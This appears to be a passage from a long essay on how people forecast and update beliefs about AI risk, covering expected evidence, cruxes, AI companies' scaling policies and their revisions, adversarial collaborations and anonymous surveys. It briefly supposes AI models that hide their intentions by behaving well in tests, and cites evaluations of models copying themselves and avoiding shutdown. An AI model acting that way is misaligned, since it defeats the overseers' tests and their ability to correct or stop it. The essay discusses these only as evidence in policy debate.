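So far, recording predictions has mostly made errors visible. This is still useful, because people in Zimmermann's experiment readily forgot bad news. If Petra writes in January that a model will break its rules in 2% of tests and the figure turns out to be 6%, her record will correct her if she later remembers expecting 6%. She can still decide that the tests were unfair, unless she also wrote down beforehand what a result of 6% would mean.

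## Saying in advance what evidence would change one's mind

Even with a forecast on record, Petra could call the tests unfair if her model breaks its rules in 6% of them, and reassuring if it breaks them in 2%. Either response sounds reasonable on its own, and after the result she only has to give one. To expose the bias, someone has to ask her before the tests run how she would respond to each result.

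### The rule of expected evidence

Probability theory requires the two responses to balance. Let *H* be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and *E* a test result that may or may not occur. If *H* is true, it is true either with *E* or without it, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*).

The chance of *H* and *E* together is the chance of *E* multiplied by the chance of *H* once *E* has occurred, which mathematicians write as P(*H* | *E*). Therefore

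P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

The probability someone gives a claim today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give it after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise the probability, another must lower it, so nobody can consistently expect every outcome to confirm their view.

Suppose Petra believes the chance of a catastrophe is 4%, and thinks a test has a 30% chance of a bad result. If a good result would lower her estimate to 3%, a bad one must raise it to about 6.3%, since 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6.3 is about 4. If she says a bad result would leave her at 4%, the average of her estimates after the test is only 3.3%, and she should lower her estimate to that before the test. In both cases, a bad result must raise her estimate if a good one would lower it.

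Worried people can also break the rule, for example by taking a model's misbehaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it has learned to hide its intentions. Good behaviour may be very weak evidence of safety, since a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. But if misbehaviour would have increased their fear, good behaviour has to reduce it at least slightly.

The rule doesn't require anyone to change their estimate much. Someone who would stay at 1% whatever happened can follow it by saying so, but they have then admitted that the test doesn't matter to them.

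### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. In a 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts looked for cruxes together. The Forecasting Research Institute then published two numerical examples about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Estimate today | Chance that the crux happens | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
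|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned person's crux is good news, and the sceptic's is bad news. Both sets of numbers satisfy the rule, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0 for the concerned person and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0 for the sceptic.

One way to value a crux is by how far resolving it should move someone on average, in either direction. The concerned person has a 20% chance of moving down 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up 4.7 points. The expected fall and the expected rise must be equal, and each is 3.76 points, so the average move is about 7.5 points. For the sceptic it is about 0.9 points.

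By this measure, a promise to change one's mind by a large amount can be worth very little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might promise to move to 50% after a major disaster, but think that disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The expected change is about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the figure for the sceptic in the table.

The institute compares a crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a concerned person who honestly reports 25% expects a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Once the crux has resolved, the expected score falls to about 0.179. The oracle would reduce it to zero, so the crux provides about 4.7% of the oracle's improvement for the concerned person, but only 1.4% for the sceptic. A logarithmic score, which responds more to proportional changes in small probabilities,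 gives about 5% and 9% respectively. These figures fit the institute's description of such questions as 5–10% as informative as the oracle. The choice of score matters because moving from 1% to 3.4% is a small change in percentage points but more than triples the estimated risk.

A crux can be valuable to both people without bringing them closer together. Suppose the two examples concerned the same event. The gap between the estimates is now 24 points, and it would shrink to about 3 if the event happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. Both people give the event a 20% chance, so the expected gap is still about 24. They can expect a crux to narrow their disagreement only if they give it different probabilities, so that at least one expects the other to be surprised.

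### Company policies as advance conditions

AI companies' safety policies say in advance what evidence would change a company's actions, rather than its beliefs. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a formula that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay if it needs more time. Outsiders can more easily see whether a company delayed a model than whether an employee changed her mind.

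Anthropic (2023) published its first policy of this kind that September. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or completed 50% of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and act without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

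In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its self-copying threshold to a "checkpoint" that led to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had decided that the level of ability it first considered did not need third-level protection. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often. But the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

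Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the third level's security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people, which the few employees able to steal a model would hardly affect. This argument is plausible, but the timing gives reason to suspect that the company changed the standard to suit the release.

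The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals and can't yet make a strong argument that its models are safe. The table shows how the main triggers and their consequences changed.

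| Date | Trigger | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model completes 50% of the self-copying tasks | Protect it from non-state attackers, and pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| May 2025 | One year's progress, observed or projected, equals two average years from 2018–2024 | At minimum, protect models from theft by states |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review |
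| April 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, or models could replace all of the company's researchers | The same |
| July 2026 | Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen without AI's help, unless models could replace all the researchers | The same |

In April, Anthropic defined doubling as making two years' progress in one. Models that normally improve ninefold in a year would therefore have to improve 81-fold. The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. If progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024, then at 1.5 units in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI's help, the February threshold would be 2 units a year and the July threshold would be 3. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to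 operationalize".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also left themselves room to relax their rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the release only of models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind introduced its "critical capability levels" in May 2024. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

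### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

By August 2026 Anthropic was close to its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its risk report that month put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

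Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

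The next day, Anthropic amended the filing again to declare that it had met the threshold. It said the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The company also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It said it was still assessing the data and what the declaration implied. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

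The declaration was consistent with the statement about Mythos 5.2, because the statement concerned a single model and the declaration concerned the company's overall pace. Anthropic's policy had also taken expectations into account before that autumn. The 2025 version covered "observed or projected" progress, and the 2026 wording was "observe or expect".

Acting on an expectation also follows from the rule of expected evidence. If a company is nearly certain that next spring's data will show a doubling, it should already be nearly certain of the doubling today. A company that waits for the data will also respond late because, as Zinner points out, researchers have already done the work that produced faster progress by the time it shows up in benchmark scores.

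But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without a date or a figure, no later result could clearly prove the declaration wrong. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also included forecasts for future models.

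The company had mixed incentives. Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $59 billion at the midpoint, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week after the declaration. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the original filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. Investors who accepted that plan might have welcomed the news. But companies selling shares can be sued for leaving out a known risk, which is a reason to disclose bad news promptly.

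Admitting that it had met the threshold also committed Anthropic to less than it would have in 2025. The policy at that time would have required security against theft by states. By November 2026, Anthropic was recommending roughly that standard to the industry, while its own plan called for research towards better security. The newer policy does require an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic had just written that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross it, so it is unclear whether the declaration triggers that requirement.

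Thresholds set in advance are difficult to design because a company's staff have a strong reason to conclude that they haven't crossed one if crossing it would force the company to stop training. Requiring less makes it easier for staff to be candid, but admitting that they have crossed the threshold then changes less.

### Moved goalposts or better information

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has made the fullest case that Anthropic changed its standards after setting them. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February revision abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He adds in a second post that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions.

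The main reply is that the early thresholds were set without enough knowledge. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it", and that rules written then for much more capable models would almost certainly not last. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its author's personal views, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky, who supported the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments.

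Ignorance explains some of Anthropic's revisions better than others. Nobody in 2023 knew how well the self-copying tasks would track real danger, so Anthropic may have learned that it had set that threshold too low. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the retreat over competition, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and wrote then that other companies' dangerous language models would not justify its own being dangerous. In version 3.4 it argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the company acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet.

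The direction of the changes is a further clue. A company that expects to loosen its rules whenever a model gets close to a limit should have written looser rules to begin with, just as someone who expects to lower an estimate should lower it now. Anthropic did tighten some rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. But most of the changes to rules that could have stopped or delayed a model weakened them. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, though growing competition could too.

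Critics can also fail to state their conditions in advance. After the February revision, Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit, but first asked where he had said so beforehand. Yudkowsky also wanted people to count only outcomes and ignore promises not yet kept or broken. But if a broken promise in 2026 is evidence for his view, each earlier year in which Anthropic could have broken the promise and didn't should have counted slightly against his view.

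### What makes a condition binding

At Anthropic, the people bound by the thresholds also interpret them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. A stronger arrangement would let someone with no stake in the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

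Publishing the conditions helps even when the company itself judges whether they have been met. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a log of changes, so critics can compare the wording and see what was removed. However, the company can publish a revision on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object first. It could give six months' notice before loosening a rule, or apply the looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train. Either would let it correct a badly drawn threshold, but would prevent it from loosening one just as a model reached it.

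Revisions should also carry a penalty. Anthropic risked its reputation when it dropped the pause, but the criticism did not stop it from offering shares to the public nine months later. A person can increase the penalty by staking money on a bet, and a company could do so by putting its conditions into a contract that someone else can enforce. Too large a penalty would also be dangerous, because it would keep bad thresholds in force after everyone had learned they were bad.

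### Whether advance conditions change minds

Stating in advance what would change one's mind could work by using people's wish to be consistent, which Christiano partly blamed for his low Olympiad forecast. Someone who has promised to raise a probability estimate from 1% to 3.37% after a certain event has to raise it to stay consistent.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, having to justify a judgment helped only people who knew beforehand that they would have to, which suggests that timing matters. In economics, registering a study made no detectable difference unless the researchers also wrote a detailed plan. A vague promise to "take the risk more seriously" after a bad result may likewise achieve little, since almost any reaction would fulfil it.

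The Forecasting Research Institute's project may provide a more direct test. In 2023 its participants estimated how various events would change their view of the risk, and most of those questions resolve by 2030. Researchers could then compare how much each participant's view changed with how much they had expected it to change. But much else will have happened in those seven years, so a participant could have good reasons for not ending up with the view they predicted. A better test would randomly assign half the forecasters to give forecasts and say what evidence would change their minds, and the other half to give forecasts alone, and then compare how much each group's views changed when the results came in.

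## Adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts

People who set their own conditions for changing their minds can set them conveniently high, or choose a test they expect to support their view. In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent has a say in both. The two sides jointly define their disagreement, design a test and publish the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the idea in the late 1990s, as Holloway (2025) recounts in *Using Adversarial Collaboration Research Theory to Advance Teamwork and Innovation*.

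### The protocol

Kahneman and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked out the procedure during a dispute about a common error. People who read about a politically active woman often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would mostly disappear if people were asked how many of 100 such women fit each description, and Kahneman doubted it. The two designed experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter. In their joint 2001 paper, they still interpreted the results differently.

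| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Both sides write down the exact claim in dispute | Attacking a caricature, or changing the claim after losing |
| They design the test together | Choosing a test that favours one's own theory |
| Each side records what it predicts and what a contrary result would mean | Hindsight, and explaining away bad news |
| A neutral arbiter settles disputes and may analyse the data | Self-serving choices in the analysis |
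| Both sides promise in advance to publish jointly | Burying an unwelcome result or overstating a welcome one |

Designing tests jointly would matter most for Petra's company. A critic who helped design them would ask for the tests the company never ran, and the evidence might then point to 20% instead of 10%. Bets, prizes and tournaments don't produce new tests in this way, because they reward people for judging the evidence they already have. But two opponents can't correct an error they share, and the company would have to give its critic access to its models.

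### The record in other fields

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard back from 29 people from 13 of the projects. They asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

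None of the 29 said that the results favoured their opponent. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. Perhaps the winners were more willing to answer the survey, or most results really were mixed, as the arbiters among the respondents thought. But motivated reasoning may also have persisted despite the procedure.

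Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do an adversarial collaboration again, and none rated the result as worse than their usual work. But all of them had finished or nearly finished a project. The researchers had found one project whose authors gave up and published separately, but nobody from an abandoned project responded, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Tetlock and Clark have also promoted the method for years. They and Isch acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the research or participants' beliefs before and after collaborating.

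Opponents who write together tend to claim less, which is a better sign that the method works. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conservatives or extremists respond less to evidence than other people, using two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Extremists were also slightly more rigid. The joint paper concludes that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted, which a team from one camp would have had less reason to write.

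Collaborations can also take five years or more, which is a long time in a dispute about AI. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), by Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, describes an experiment that supporters of three theories of consciousness designed together. One theory holds that what people consciously see changes only when they actively look or attend. The experimenters make a target vanish from awareness, then compare how soon it reappears when people move their eyes to it and when the image moves instead. All three camps have agreed that if moving the eyes makes no difference, this is strong evidence against the theory. Each camp also recorded how confident it was in its predictions, so that a result counts for more where a theory made a firm prediction. A second laboratory with no stake in the outcome repeats the experiment. The group began planning in 2020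 and was still collecting data when it published the protocol in December 2025.

AI could do some of the work of adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used it in a dispute between two groups of psychologists. An AI assistant might summarise each side's position or suggest tests that neither had thought of. In a dispute about AI risk, both sides would have to check the assistant for the kind of bias that Betley and colleagues found.

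### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023, after participants in its 2022 tournament had mostly failed to persuade one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

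The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They paid everyone by the hour, so nobody earned more by being accurate or persuasive. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

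Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers together came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030.

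| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had come out that March. Only one cited something like an argument about the danger itself, namely a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group.

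### Four explanations for the disagreement

One of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the two sides had not understood each other. Alexander and other readers had suggested this about the tournament, where many participants may never have encountered the arguments for extinction risk. The 2023 results are moderate evidence against this explanation. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought killing literally everyone would be very hard. However, the researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants said, without being asked, that their opponents had not.

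*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who know least about safety concepts are also the least worried. That could mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people read more about them. Results from the 2023 project favour the second explanation, at least for superforecasters, because 80 hours of work barely changed the sceptics' views.

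The second explanation, that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030, was true but accounted for little of the gap. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, if it happened, and many concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. Learning the answer should shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

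Some common topics of public debate turned out to be poor cruxes. Learning whether AI had sped up American growth before 2030 would not change the median estimate in either group. Ten of the 22 participants thought that world growth above 15% in a year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such a boom would show that people could control powerful AI, while others reasoned that it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

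For each side, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether its own experts would change their minds. Sceptics would respond if superforecasters did, and the concerned would respond if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about safety researchers said such a change wouldn't affect them at all. Listening to trusted peers is reasonable if they have noticed something new, but if everyone in a camp waits for the others to move first, the camp may respond late to evidence that each member would have found persuasive alone.

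The third explanation is that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

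The researchers also asked about a broader set of disasters, including human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

| When AI causes such a disaster | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

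The near-agreement over a thousand years is a main finding of the version in *Risk Analysis*. It suggests that many of the sceptics think AI is dangerous but slow. Several of them called even a 1% risk alarmingly high. But the groups came close partly because the question counted extinction and a miserable future as the same kind of outcome, and nobody will be able to score a forecast for the year 3023. Their estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone before 2100 without a human intending it still differed by more than a hundredfold.

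The last explanation was a difference in worldview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as happened to large mammals on most continents. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

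Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on whether people break extinction or survival into steps. A sceptic might think extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, which puts the risk at 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned person might think survival requires four things to go right, each with a 93% chance given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves a risk of about 25%. None of the individual numbers looks extreme, yet the two results match the groups' initial median estimates. Participants made similar arguments. One sceptic stressed the number of steps needed for extinction, and a concerned participant replied in effect that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also needs many things to happen.

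*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, supports this explanation with evidence from a very different kind of debate. It used language models to break down arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. The speakers hardly disagreed about moral values. On extinction, they disagreed about cause and effect in complex systems, particularly how much of a system's behaviour its designers determine and how much emerges on its own.

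### Why so little changed

The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration completed only half of it, so it is too early to conclude that the method failed. Kahneman and Hertwig could run their experiments and look at the results. The 2023 participants agreed on questions and recorded how each answer would affect their views, but most of the answers are not due until 2030.

The project also had some fixable faults. Its definition of existential catastrophe required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A reader of the institute's summary found this focus misleading, because he thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were about five times as likely as extinction. One concerned participant lowered an estimate partly by moving probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which counted only if it also caused such a collapse. But a wider definition wouldn't have closed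 the gap between the groups. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median estimate was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among skeptics. The institute also wonders whether fewer people, meeting in person over a longer period, would have done better.

The forecasts fit the worldview explanation well. Reasonable people with different assumptions can hear each other out and still disagree, but they can't easily do so while treating each other as equally good judges. If the two groups had treated each other that way, they would have converged on a forecast between 0.1% and 25% as soon as they saw each other's numbers. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.8%. Each group evidently trusted its own judgment far more than the other's, and neither had a track record that could show whose was better, because accuracy on short-run questions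 in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute raises motives as another possible reason that argument had so little effect, but money and status explain these results rather poorly. Several of the concerned participants had made AI safety their career. A superforecaster had less to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%, although a reputation for staying calm when others panic also has some value. Yet the sceptics barely moved despite their weaker stake, and every concerned participant who moved did so against their professional interest.

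The two explanations can both be true, because motivated reasoning can influence which starting assumption someone finds natural. A person who wants AI to be safe can start from the fact that most predictions of doom were wrong, and one who wants to be doing vital work can start from the extinction of the mammoths. An opponent can point to a different precedent but can't prove that it is the right one.

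The study also left out the people with the largest stakes, so it provides little evidence about how the founders of AI companies, or employees with shares, would respond to the same eight weeks.

### Who chose the participants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a longtime funder of work on the dangers of AI, paid for the project. Its staff suggested or approved participants for the concerned group. They also recommended reading for the sceptics, including essays by Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder. The researchers arranged three seminars for the sceptics with experts on AI risk, one of whom was from the foundation. They don't describe any matching sceptical reading for the concerned group.

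So most of the organised persuasion went in one direction, yet it moved the sceptics by only 0.02 percentage points. That makes it hard to argue that the funder bought the result, since a foundation hoping to show that informed people come to share its fears would have wanted a larger shift.

The recruitment matters more for what the figures represent. Foundation staff know the people they fund and admire, so the concerned group may speak for only one school of thought about AI. Critics who worry about AI for other reasons, or machine learning researchers with middling estimates, had little chance of being included. The researchers chose people whose views were far apart, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure the range of expert opinion. In a future project, each camp could nominate its own members and choose its opponents' reading list, and an arbiter with no ties to the funder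 could approve both.

### Joint statements, public talks and open letters

Opponents can publish together without running a test. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had worked on *AI 2027*, wrote an article with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity. The four and a fifth co-author agreed that AI systems much more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if they arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They still disagreed about how soon such systems would come.

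An article like this takes less work than a full adversarial collaboration, and it shows policymakers which measures both camps would support. It also moves the dispute from whether very powerful AI would be dangerous to when it will exist, a question that evidence can gradually answer. But the authors chose which points to include, and without recorded predictions or an arbiter, it can't show that either side had been wrong.

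A single evening can change more minds than eight weeks of argument if the listeners are newer to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

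Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Respondents also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But the survey measured persuasion, which is easy to mistake for learning when one agrees with the speaker, and a good speaker with a weak case could have had the same effect. The audience had chosen to attend, nobody on stage defended the opposite view, and one of the two people reporting the results had given the talk.

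Public disputes between named opponents can go worse. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will be catastrophic, to a debate. Pinker declined because he said live debates are confrontational and don't help find the truth, and he set out his arguments in an open letter. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that he agreed about debates but "didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth". He thought Pinker's writing on AI had been dishonourable and wanted to watch him squirm.

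The letter contains a good argument. Pinker had said that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superintelligent machines. Alexander answered that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones, and that Pinker had repeatedly expected progress to stall. In 2022, for example, they disagreed about whether larger models would overcome simple errors such as failing to add one trophy to two, and the next model did so easily. Alexander was right about that, but Pinker could accept the result and still hold that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

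An arbiter would have required Pinker to say which problems he expects AI to remain bad at, and by what date he would admit he was wrong. Alexander would have had to say what failure would make him less worried. Instead, each man chose which of the other's claims to answer, and readers could decide who had won though neither had risked a prediction.

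## Anonymous surveys and statements

Alexander and Pinker argued in front of their readers, so conceding a point would have hurt either man's standing. An employee who answers her company's survey may risk more, because her manager could read her answers. Anonymity removes that risk, so it can make her answers more sincere, but it can't correct a distorted belief. Petra might admit to her 4% estimate on an anonymous form, but anonymity wouldn't change the estimate.

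Anonymity can make a distorted belief seem more credible. If most of Petra's colleagues share her view, the company can announce that hundreds of insiders, answering in confidence, put the risk at 4%. Readers would be right to think that the staff answered honestly, but nobody would have run the missing tests.

### Ways to protect a respondent

In a confidential survey, the organiser may know who gave each answer but promises to publish only totals, whereas in an anonymous survey even the organiser doesn't know. Both confidentiality and anonymity are hard to protect in a small organisation. If a company with 1,000 staff breaks down its results by 20 teams and five levels of seniority, the average group has ten people. Some groups will have only one person, and colleagues can work out what that person said.

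The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange arguments anonymously, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or back down in public. Each expert first gives an estimate alone. The organiser then sends everyone the group's median and range, often with reasons for the unusual answers, and asks for new estimates. After a few rounds, the median of the final answers becomes the group's forecast.

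In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of those studies asked students questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used repeated rounds and mostly anonymous usernames, and few participants changed their minds.

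Open letters can use verified anonymous signatures. The organiser checks where a signer works, perhaps by sending a link to their work email address, and publishes only the employer's name. The signer has to trust the organiser, and the employer may be able to see the email. A cryptographic method can separate the check from the signature. It works like stamping a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The stamp goes through to the slip inside, so an employee can later submit a stamped slip that the checker has never read.

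### The list experiment

A list experiment protects respondents' privacy even from the organiser. Suppose researchers want to know how many employees think their company should stop training larger models. They randomly split the staff into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I would like to work from home more often", and the treated group sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three.

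If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the treated group with 2.5, about 40% of staff hold the sensitive view. The random split makes the groups alike on the first four statements, apart from chance, so the extra 0.4 has to come from the fifth.

The protection makes the result much less precise, because differences in how people feel about working from home now add noise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

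1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Asking all 400 people directly would give a margin of about 5 points if they answered honestly. A list experiment would need about 6,100 people to match that, which is more than the 5,567 Anthropic employees on LinkedIn in July 2026.

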